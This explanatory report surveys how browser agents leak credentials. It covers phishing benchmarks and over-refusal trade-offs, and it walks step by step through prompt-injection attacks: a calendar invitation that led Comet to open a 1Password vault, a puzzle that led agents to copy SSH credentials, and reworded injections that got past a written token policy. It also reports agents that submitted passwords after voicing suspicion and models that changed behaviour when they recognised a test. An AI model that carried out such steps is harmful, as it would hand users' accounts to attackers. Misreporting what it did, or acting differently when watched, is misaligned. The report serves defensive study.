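An earlier study did include login credentials. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight products to find the cheapest shoes on a page of links. One link led to a page on another site with a form for an email address, a zip code or a username and password. One version of that page showed the price and offered a discount for submitting the information, while the other hid the price until the visitor submitted something.

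The researchers invented a user called Sarah, whose details included the username and password she used for "most sites". Depending on what each product supported, they supplied these details through personalisation settings, a connected email account, an earlier chat message or saved memory, or data saved in the browser.

Of the six agents that could be tested with an earlier chat or saved memory, two gave the login to the shoe page. Browserbase's Director did so both when the page offered a discount and when it hid the price. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use entered the login to get the discount, but asked the user what to do when the price was hidden. Both agents also disclosed Sarah's race and sexual orientation in follow-up tests, and Director disclosed a credit card number. A third product, Claude for Chrome, disclosed only her age and zip code, and only when the page hid the price.

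The other agents mostly entered placeholders such as "test@example.com" or reported that they couldn't find a price. ChatGPT Agent once worked out the user's zip code from the internet connection and submitted it, although the user had never supplied it.

The agents handled saved passwords better. The researchers stored a password for the shoe page in the browser's autofill in three of the products, and none of the three entered it. A saved password need not enter the model's context, so this fits the ghost-field results, where stronger models were more likely to disclose data that the user had pasted into the chat.

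The study shows that some commercial agents would give a password to a page that had no need for it, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. The paper doesn't say how many times each test was repeated, and the products date from autumn 2025. An agent could also read "most sites" as permission to use the password widely. Director's developers dismissed the report, while Anthropic asked for more information. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests the separate question of whether an agent can recognise a fake login page, using invented credentials on simulated sites.

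### A worked form for the kettle

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a family of browser agents to follow a good starting rule for forms. The agent fills in what the user has provided, asks for any required information that is missing, and gets permission before submitting, unless the user has already given it. The researchers also screened out training examples in which the agent made up details about the user instead of asking.

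This rule discourages guessing and searching, but it isn't enough for credentials, because an agent that asks for every missing required item would also ask for a password. The agent needs to consider whether the site should have the information at all.

The table shows both tests applied to the kettle return. The user has written a note with the item, purchase date and reason for the return, asked the agent to find the order in the shop account, and let it read the calendar. The courier's password is in the chat.

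| Field on the returns form | What to do | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Item, purchase date and reason (required) | Send | Use the user's note. |
| Order number (required) | Send | Copy it from this order's page. Ask if two orders match. |
| Email address (required) | Send or ask | Use the address shown on the order. If there isn't one, ask and don't guess. |
| Collection day (required) | Send | Give a free day, without the appointments that rule out the others. |
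| Collection address (required) | Ask | Offer the order's delivery address for the user to confirm. Don't open the address book. |
| Refund method (required) | Send or ask | Choose the original payment method. If the form wants card or bank details, stop and let the user decide. |
| Phone number (optional) | Leave blank | Send one only if the user supplied it for this return. |
| Earlier contact with support (optional) | Leave blank | The shop can accept the return without it. |
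| Backup contact (optional) | Leave blank | This would disclose another person's details. |
| Comments (optional) | Leave blank | If the fault needs explaining, use only the reason in the note. |
| Password or one-time code, even if required | Leave blank and ask | Stop and tell the user what the form wants. Never try the courier's password. |
| Any box in the page's code but not on the screen | Leave alone | Don't add or change anything. |
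| Submit button | Ask | Show the user every value first, unless the user has already approved the submission. |

The comments box needs particular care because it accepts any text. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents put private facts into free-text fields such as notes and descriptions even when the other fields restricted what they could send. If the agent summarizes the task so far in the comments box, it could easily include the courier's password or the reason the user is at home on Thursday.

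The agent should be stricter about passwords than about other required fields. A missing phone number might delay the collection, and the user can reasonably decide to supply it. A password box on a returns form means either that the shop has signed the user out or that something is wrong, and in both cases the agent should stop. The agent should never enter a session cookie or an access token in this form, because the browser sends the shop's cookie itself and the shop doesn't need the calendar's token.

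## Can an agent tell a genuine login page from a fake?

If the shop has signed the user out, a password box is a normal part of the kettle errand. But the login page may be fake if the agent reached it through a link in an email about the return, since a phisher can copy the shop's logo, layout and wording exactly. The phisher normally can't use the shop's web address, so the agent needs to check the address before it enters the password.

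Agents don't always check whether a login page is genuine. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes tests of early AI browsers, including one on a live phishing site that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Perplexity's Comet browser opened the link from an email and entered a bank username and password, according to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*. One trial of one product can't show how often agents are fooled, and several research groups have since built large sets of fake sites to measure this.

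### A vault, a page and a set of addresses

*CredLeakBench* sets out the problem formally. The agent holds a vault *V* of pairs (*b*, *F*), where *b* is a service and *F* is the user's credentials and other account data for it. Each service has a set of authorised destinations, *A*(*b*). The agent arrives at a destination *d* that appears to belong to service *b*. A leak occurs if the agent submits anything from *F* when *d* is not in *A*(*b*).

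The attacker controls how the page looks but not which destinations are authorised. The right decision therefore depends only on the destination, *d*, and the set of authorised destinations, *A*(*b*). In the benchmark, *A*(*b*) contains only the service's official host name over valid HTTPS. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires the server to prove with a certificate that it controls the host name.

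The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health providers. They made fake login pages by changing the address, the connection or the match between page and host in one of eight ways. Each fake had a genuine counterpart for the same service with the same style of request, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. Seven models used the same simple browsing tools. The researchers counted a leak only when a submitted value matched something in the vault, regardless of what the agent reported afterwards.

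They tested the agents in three settings:

- Directed: the user supplies a link and asks the agent to sign in. There were 256 fake and 256 genuine cases.
- Autonomous: the agent has the whole vault and the user asks it to sort an inbox, without mentioning any login. There were 128 fake and 128 genuine cases.
- Recovery: a phishing email refers to a task that the user really does need to do, and the agent can find the right address elsewhere.

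The leak rate is the share of fake cases in which the agent sent account data. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine cases in which it submitted no form, whether or not it explicitly refused.

| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
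| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting, mostly because it signed in less often. Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. The average of its success rates on fake and genuine pages fell from 81.1% to 54.9%. An agent that never signed in anywhere would score 50%, so Opus 4.8's low leak rate is poor evidence that it recognised the fakes.

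The term "false refusal" is too harsh for some of this behaviour. A user who asks an agent to sort an inbox may not want it to sign in to a bank, even when the bank's email is real, so the 88.3% partly measures a reluctance that some users would welcome.

### The missing "s" in HTTPS

The next table gives leak rates for each kind of fake, for two of the models.

| What was wrong with the page | Opus 4.8, directed | Opus 4.8, autonomous | GPT-5-mini, directed | GPT-5-mini, autonomous |
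|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right host name, no encryption | 90.6% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 56.2% |
| Right name, wrong ending | 43.8% | 0% | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| Numeric IP address instead of a name | 34.4% | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Page and host name different services | 25.0% | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Service's name placed under another domain | 21.9% | 0% | 37.5% | 6.2% |
| Look-alike character | 15.6% | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
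| One-letter misspelling | 9.4% | 0% | 37.5% | 6.2% |
| Certificate warning before the login form | 9.4% | 0% | 56.2% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.8 caught most misspellings but sent the password to nearly every unencrypted page when the user had asked it to sign in (the directed setting). The paper's 51.6% average for unencrypted pages combines the directed and autonomous settings, which hides how badly the model did in the directed one.

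The only sign of trouble on these pages was an address beginning with `http` instead of `https`. The researchers conclude that when agents check an address at all, they compare the host name and ignore the rest. A certificate warning gives the model a page of text describing the problem, which may be why Opus usually stopped there. An unencrypted page has no such text, but it is still dangerous because anyone who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can read the password or replace the page with their own.

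Pages on the right host name account for a good part of the leakage, but not all of it. One could argue that these aren't really fake login pages, and leaving them out lowers the directed leak rate to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8.

### Giving the agent the right address

General advice to act safely had little effect. In the directed setting, it lowered GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 70.3%, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with the advice.

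Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare that with the page's domain worked much better. GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false-refusal rate fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. An agent that knows the right address has less reason to refuse a genuine page.

The size of the improvement is partly due to the benchmark's design. The services are fictional, and half of the directed cases didn't include the official domain. Without that domain, an agent can't know whether a credit union called Kestrel uses `kestrel-credit.example` or `kestrel-credit.invalid`. A model might do better with famous services than these rates suggest, because it may already know the address of a large bank, but it may have to guess the address of a small courier company.

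Even when given the official domain, Sonnet 5 leaked in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 12.0%. Unencrypted pages made up 12.5% of the fakes, so the two models may have caught almost every wrong host name and missed only the lack of encryption, which the instruction didn't mention.

The wording of the user's request mattered too. When the user asked for a check before signing in, GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the model did not complete 46.9% of genuine logins, compared with none after a neutral request. Six of the seven models leaked less when a user asking for a login claimed to be in a hurry, although urgency often has the opposite effect on people.

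In the autonomous setting, the researchers also tried a written policy that restricted vault data to each account's official domain. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its false-refusal rate rose from 31.2% to 87.5%. As with the written instructions in *GapLeak*, no software enforced the policy.

### A thousand logins

The benchmark has equal numbers of fake and genuine pages, but a real user meets far more genuine ones. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 login pages, of which 10 are fake. The expected number of leaks is 10 times the leak rate, and the expected number of genuine logins refused is 990 times the false-refusal rate.

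| Agent | Passwords sent to fakes | Genuine logins left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Always signs in | 10 | 0 |
| Never signs in | 0 | 990 |
| Opus 4.8, directed rates | 3.1 | 65 |
| Opus 4.8, autonomous rates | 0.2 | 874 |
| GPT-5-mini, no guidance | 7.2 | 248 |
| GPT-5-mini, cautious request | 0.9 | 464 |
| GPT-5-mini, official domain and instruction | 2.2 | 16 |

Moving Opus 4.8 from its directed to its autonomous behaviour prevents about three leaks but leaves about 809 more genuine logins undone, or roughly 275 for each leak prevented. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a bank account holding someone's savings, but few people would accept it for a shop account.

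When an agent stops at a login page, the page is often genuine. With the directed rates, Opus 4.8 stops at about 7 fake pages and 65 genuine ones, so about one stop in ten is justified. A user who sees nine false alarms for each justified stop may start telling the agent to carry on. GPT-5-mini with the official domain stops at about 8 fake pages and 16 genuine ones, so about one stop in three is justified.

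### Finding the real page afterwards

Refusing a fake page can leave the user's real task undone. For example, a phishing email may ask for a courier fee when the user does owe the courier money. The recovery setting tests whether the agent ignores the link, finds the courier's real site and signs in there.

Agents seldom recovered from fake login pages. Across 672 cases in which recovery was possible, their success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7%. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it also leaked data in 10.4% of cases. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when the vault held the full sign-in address, and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an earlier email.

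Opus 4.8 never leaked the token, but it also never recovered. In most cases it flagged the request instead of dealing with it, which is reasonable if the user is available to take over. The low recovery rates matter more for an agent that is meant to work alone.

### A login the task did not need

In the directed setting, the user wants to sign in, but a phisher can also make a login look necessary when it isn't. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each. The pop-up presented signing in as a step towards continuing and led to a login page the researchers controlled. The 1,175 user tasks were ordinary ones, such as finding information or comparing products.

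Across four models, agents followed the pop-up in 93% of runs and entered sensitive information in 86%. The attacker didn't need to know the user's task or which agent would visit. Defences based on instructions and on supervising the agent's actions reduced the leaks but didn't stop them.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all now old, so the 86% may not apply to current agents. Guo and colleagues also tested three agent designs with GPT-4o, and success averaged 79%. One design had a separate component to validate progress, and they suggest the resulting persistence may have helped the agent complete the fake login once it had accepted the login as part of the task. An agent should therefore check whether the task needs a login, which comparing kettles does not, before checking whether the login page is genuine.

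### Agents that voice suspicion and submit anyway

An agent can recognise a fake login page and still send the password. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document and reached an imitation Microsoft login page. It fetched the user's password from a simulated vault and submitted it, and only afterwards pointed out that the domain was a look-alike and correctly explained the trick.

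Researchers independent of 1Password, which sells a password manager, found the same pattern on a larger scale. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scammer4U, a benchmark of 91 fraudulent sites, and tests four models on it. The models were given a profile that included a password, a payment card and a US social security number. Without privacy guidance, agents sent at least one such critical item in 72.7% of sessions. The rate was 49.4% under the most demanding guidance, which required the agent to stop before any submission and ask itself whether the site was safe.

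In that version, agents that had flagged the site as suspicious still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions. The rate was about 66% when the agent raised no suspicion, based on the 30.2-point gap that Roy and colleagues report. Agents that noticed the fraud therefore leaked data less often, but noticing it didn't reliably prevent leaks. Some agents wrote that they had checked enough and could proceed. Others reasoned that the page looked like a real bank's, or that the form was labeled secure.

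A model's written reasoning doesn't control its next action the way a condition in a program does. Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence should use a check outside the agent's reasoning to intercept the submission itself, rather than wait for the agent to report a problem.

### Results for newer models

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 363 scam sites rebuilt from reported cases and 53 legitimate sites. On the credential-phishing sites, the scam succeeded in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the model. The same agents completed 94% to 100% of tasks on the legitimate sites.

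These results look far better than the earlier ones, but newer models don't fully explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was tested in both studies, fell for 6% of the credential-phishing sites in *ScamWorld* but leaked credentials on 49.9% of the directed fakes in *CredLeakBench*. The tests differ in the clues available to the agent. Wu and colleagues ensured that every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step, while most of the *CredLeakBench* fakes could be recognized only by their address.

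The agents in *ScamWorld* seem to have relied mainly on the page's content. When they detected a scam, only 3.2% of their responses cited the address alone, and hiding the address made little difference. An agent that judges a page by its content has little protection against a phisher who copies a genuine login page without adding anything odd.

When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the fraudulent sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Evidently, they could recognize most scams but didn't always do so while working on a task. A one-sentence warning in the user's request that some sites may be scams cut successful deception by 24 percentage points in the three models tested and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. This was a much better tradeoff than cautious requests produced in *CredLeakBench*.

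In 45% of the runs that ended in deception, the agent had named a specific risk but still went ahead, though most of these runs involved payments rather than passwords. The concern often appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its messages, so a user who read only the messages would have missed it.

Attackers can also adapt to the agent they are targeting. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found that six email agents safely handled every phishing email from public collections, but several failed when the researchers tailored new emails to each agent's weaknesses. A low leak rate on a fixed set of fakes is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a phisher who can keep trying. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* reports that even plain sites with no hidden text or planted instructions drew sensitive data from recent models, including when the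 researchers had told the agents not to share it.

### Matching the origin in code

A password manager can avoid most of this judgement, because it stores each login together with the address where the login belongs:

1. The user saves the password on the shop's genuine site, and the manager records the site's origin: the scheme, host name and port.
2. When a page later asks for a password, the browser gives the manager that page's origin. The page's text and images can't change it.
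3. The manager's code compares the two origins. It offers the password if they match and offers nothing if they don't.

In the formal terms above, the code tests whether *d* is in *A*(*b*), while a model without the official address has to estimate this from appearances. A misspelling, a different domain ending, a look-alike character, a numeric address and a misleading subdomain all produce a different host name, so the page fails the test however convincing it looks. An unencrypted page also fails, because `http` and `https` are different schemes. A page with the courier's branding on another company's host gets no courier password, because the manager looks up passwords by host.

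Origin matching doesn't catch an invalid certificate, because the address still matches the genuine one. The browser has to block that connection, and the agent shouldn't be able to click past the warning. Products differ in how strictly they match addresses. Some accept any subdomain of the saved domain, which is convenient for companies with several login pages but extends trust to every subdomain.

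A passkey goes further by replacing the password with a private key. The user's device or password manager holds the key and signs a fresh challenge from the service at each login. The browser lets a site use only the passkeys created for its own domain, and the signed reply includes the page's origin. A fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real one, so a phishing kit such as Tycoon2FA can't relay the login. But a passkey doesn't protect the session cookie that the service issues after login.

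This protection disappears if the agent can get the password another way. In Meller's test, the agent read the password from the vault and typed it into the page, so no code compared the origins. The same could happen with the courier's password that the user pasted into the chat. The password manager has to fill in the page without showing the password to the model, as 1Password does in its integration with Claude.

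The saved address must be correct, because a password manager will offer a password to a fake site if the user first saved it there. Strict matching can also refuse a genuine page, for example after the shop moves its login to a new domain. The user can then confirm the new address through a trusted route, such as the shop's app or a printed receipt, and update the saved entry. If the manager offers no password on what looks like the shop's login page, the agent should stop and report the address rather than ask the user to paste the password.

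## Can hidden instructions make an agent give up a credential?

Yes, researchers have done this with several commercial agents, including some whose task gave them no reason to open the site that held the credential. In the kettle errand, an instruction planted in a product review could lead the agent to open another site where the user is signed in, read a password or key there, and send it to the reviewer. A review can't do this in an ordinary browser, because the browser stops one site from reading another site's data.

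### One reader for every site

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops a page's scripts from reading or changing content that belongs to another origin. If a user has a bank open in one tab and an unsafe site in another, the unsafe site can't read the account balance. The policy also applies within a page. An advertisement often sits in a frame, which displays content from a different site, and neither the frame nor the page around it can read the other.

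The policy controls scripts, but an agent isn't a script belonging to one site. It reads the shop, the calendar and the e-mail account, and the text from all of them goes into the same context. It can then type something it read on one site into a form on another. The errand requires this, since the agent has to find a free day in the calendar and enter it in the returns form.

The agent normally can't read the shop's session cookie, but many other credentials appear as ordinary text on a page, such as an API key in an account's settings or a one-time code in an e-mail.

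In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven products handle this separation. In January and February 2026, they built test websites and asked each agent about content in frames, other tabs and text boxes. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. Microsoft, which makes one of the seven products, helped fund the study.

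| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads a masked password | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
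| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents in the table can both read across sites and type, so a successful prompt injection could make them copy text from one site to another. Copilot could read every open tab but could not type what it found into a page. Firefox's agent received only the text of the page the user chose to summarise, which made it the safest and least useful of the group.

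The dots in a password box hide the characters from people looking at the screen, but the characters are still in the page's DOM, and two of the agents read them there. A password filled in by a password manager could therefore reach the model if the agent inspects the box before submitting the form.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a full attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. In their scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site. Text on the page tells the agent to include the frame's content in the summary and put the summary into a form, which then submits itself. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because an advertisement could do it, while the first attack needs a sensitive site to load inside someone else's page, which such sites often refuse to do.

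In their basic test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner told each agent to do whatever the page instructed, which is more help than a real attacker gets. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete prompt-injection attack. The study doesn't show how easily an attack would succeed against the three agents that refused, because the researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated injections. The refusals came from the models' training, and nothing in the browser would have stopped the transfer if a model had complied. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington's news service that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

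Agents also carry data between sites when no one is attacking. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for such transfers and found that existing products frequently broke the same-origin policy, both during harmless tasks and under attack. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending that policy to agents. This would help, but some leaks happen within a single site. *SPIDES* (2026), a study of information-flow control for agents, gives the example of a private message on a social network containing an instruction to copy the user's recovery e-mail address into their public profile there.

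### A calendar invitation that opened a password vault

In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet. The security company Zenity then tested whether a stranger's text could get Comet to access the user's 1Password vault. It published the results on 3 March 2026 as part of a family of vulnerabilities it calls PleaseFix (Zenity, 2026).

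Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack. The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top. Further down, where the user is unlikely to scroll, are instructions formatted to resemble parts of Comet's own interface. The rest happens after the user asks Comet to deal with the meeting:

1. Comet reads the whole invitation and merges the attacker's steps with the user's request.
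2. It opens 1Password's website. The extension is unlocked, so it signs Comet in automatically.
3. It searches the vault, opens an entry and reveals the password, which puts the username and password in the model's context.
4. It opens a web address on the attacker's server that has the username and password written into it.
5. It returns to the calendar and reports that the task is complete.

All of this can happen in the background while the user looks at the calendar. The extension in Zenity's tests stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so the attacker didn't need to time the attack precisely.

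Comet read the password on 1Password's genuine site and then copied it elsewhere as text, so the password manager's origin matching didn't prevent the theft.

In a second version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself. The extension filled in the current password when the site asked for it, because the site was genuine. Comet then collected the account's e-mail address and its Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires, along with the password, to sign in on a new device. With these, the attacker could take over the account and everything in it. Two-factor authentication would have stopped the takeover but not the theft of individual entries.

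Zenity reported the problem to 1Password and Perplexity on 3 November 2025. On 24 November, 1Password concluded that it wasn't a vulnerability in its product, but still added protections and published an advisory on 30 January 2026. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) attributes the risk to AI-assisted browsing in general, since the extension only does what a signed-in user could do. That is accurate, but the attack worked because the extension let the agent do what the signed-in user could. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 4 December and introduced its own measures on 13 February 2026.

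| Change | Company | Does the user have to turn it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the extension signing in to 1Password's website automatically | 1Password | Yes |
| Ask the user before filling in a login | 1Password | Yes |
| Bar the agent from chosen sites | Perplexity | Yes, site by site |
| Better detection of injected instructions | Perplexity | No, built into Comet |
| Stricter confirmation before sensitive actions | Perplexity | No, built into Comet |

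Zenity Labs considers blocking the agent from sites the user lists the strongest of Perplexity's measures, because it works regardless of what the model has read. It would have prevented the whole attack if the user had listed 1Password. Turning on both of 1Password's settings would also have prevented it. The built-in changes are weaker, because hidden instructions with new wording may get past the detector, and people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without reading.

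Perplexity did apply a fixed limit by default to a related attack, in which a calendar invitation made Comet open files on the user's computer. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the company blocked access to local files in the browser's code. Zenity found a way around the first version, and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. A block in code can have flaws too, but engineers can find and fix a specific flaw more easily than they can fix a model's judgement.

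Zenity Labs doesn't report how often the vault attack on Comet succeeded or claim that criminals used it. Callahan reports in Forkast that in August 2026 Zenity demonstrated hidden-instruction attacks on five agentic browsers, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, and that some vendors declined to patch.

### A game that ended in a code repository

In PleaseFix, the attacker disguised the instructions as part of the user's task. The security company LayerX tried a different approach, called BioShocking, which persuaded agents that they were playing a game in which the normal rules didn't apply.

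LayerX built a web page with a puzzle and asked six agents to solve it. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an agent had worked this out, the next step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected the browser to the user's work repository on GitHub, a code storage site where the user was already signed in. The text box contained SSH credentials, which give access to remote computers. All six agents copied them and passed them to the attacker as a step in the puzzle.

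The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test. LayerX doesn't say how many times it tested each agent, so "six out of six" shows that each product could fail, but not how often. The user also had to send the agent to the malicious page, which an attack through a calendar invitation doesn't require.

LayerX reported the problem to every vendor. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the findings on 24 June 2026, about eight months after the first reports. The responses below come from LayerX's account.

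| Agent | Vendor | Date of report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the problem |
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | Did not respond |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | Did not respond |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | Did not respond |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Tried a fix, which failed |

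LayerX recommends that agents ask permission before reading data from a signed-in account and treat a page as suspicious if it claims that the usual rules are suspended. The first recommendation is easier to enforce because software outside the model can detect that the browser has moved from a puzzle site to GitHub, however the model interprets the game. LayerX also recommends letting users limit what an agent can reach during a task, since a puzzle doesn't require access to a code repository.

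### What training has achieved

Developers train their models to treat text from web pages and tools as information rather than as orders. This is a sensible first defence because it needs no setup by the user, works on sites that no one has put on a list, and can stop misuse as well as disclosure. It was also the only thing that protected users of three browsers in the Washington study.

Agents' resistance to hidden instructions has improved quickly. In 2025, Shapira and colleagues reported that injections worded as help with the task succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The harms they demonstrated included password theft. Developers now publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. SuperAlign, a website that summarises Anthropic's results, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026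 card, covers Claude Mythos Preview and some competing models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success within many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the same with extra safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 |
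| Claude Opus 4.6, coding with restricted tools | not given | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 0.43% | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, ART benchmark | 0.6% | 4.8% within 100 |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model, ART benchmark | not given | 75.6% within 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.77% (average) | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, indirect injection | 3.32% (average) | not given |
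| GPT-5.6 Luna, indirect injection | 2.94% (average) | not given |

On the computer-use test, the success rate for a single attack attempt fell about fortyfold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Figures from different companies aren't comparable because each chose its own attacks and tasks. The figures also cover many kinds of injected instructions, so they aren't rates of credential theft. Results vary widely by type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user's side of the conversation, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in pages, e-mails and files.

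Newer models have probably improved further. Anthropic's June 2026 card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that its largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later card, notes another improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the release that has since replaced those models too. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, a related but different problem in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. The Gemini figure comes from models that Google had released by April 2026 and is a poor guide to its current ones.

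A model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test than it would on a real task. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the latest card doesn't establish whether it does. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The audit covered behaviour in general, so this doesn't prove that the injection rates are too low, but it is a reason not to treat them as measurements of real use.

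### A written rule that made little difference

If training isn't enough, the agent's makers can add a rule against revealing credentials. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much such a rule helps. They gave a model a fake session token, a policy against sending it anywhere except one trusted host, and the task of summarising a web page. The model could take only one step, either finishing or posting data to an address. They counted an attack as successful only if the model leaked the token when the page contained an instruction and kept it when the page did not.

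GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten types of fairly obvious attack, such as a direct command or text hidden in the page's code. The attack was then rewritten so that the token appeared to be a routine part of the request, for example a value needed to check that the data had arrived intact. Across eight versions, including one left in its original wording, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of 160 trials. Two of the versions succeeded every time.

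To test the confidentiality policy, Rahman and Kim ran the eight versions again with and without it, using only GPT-4o and 160 trials per condition. The model leaked the token in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it. This gap of six percentage points is too small to show that the policy had any effect. In the earlier run, the same set-up with the policy had leaked the token in 40% of trials, so chance alone moved the result by eight points.

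The model treated the token as a checksum when adding it to the end of a summary, and apparently didn't recognize that the rule against disclosing secrets applied. The policy covered disclosure in general terms, and the attacker had avoided any wording that suggested disclosure.

The wording of the attacker's page had a much larger effect. Rahman and Kim took one page that worked and changed only the name of the field meant to hold the token and a clause justifying it.

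| What the page called the field | Leaks by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| A signature | 10 of 10 |
| An arbitrary identifier, such as a request number | 10 of 40 |
| A credential | 0 of 20 |

Calling the value a credential stopped the attack on GPT-4o in all 20 trials, which suggests that the model had learned to protect things described as credentials. That behavior offers little protection, because the attacker chooses the description. With only 20 trials, the true leak rate could also be as high as 16%. GPT-4o never sent the token when a page asked for it as a required authentication value, but the weaker GPT-4o-mini did in 85% of trials.

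A more detailed rule worked better at first. The researchers told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", and it leaked the token in none of 120 trials. When they removed the words "in any form" but kept the list of specific behaviours, it leaked the token in 48.8% of 80 trials. A developer who writes such a rule can't tell in advance which phrase the protection depends on.

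Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore injected instructions. On a small Llama model, it stopped a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed every time. The reworded attacks still extracted the token in 32.5% of trials. SecAlign's developers hadn't trained it for this setting, so the result is evidence about how well the training transfers to agents and doesn't contradict their original findings. When Rahman and Kim split the agent into one part that read the page and another that held the token, the reworded attacks leaked nothing.

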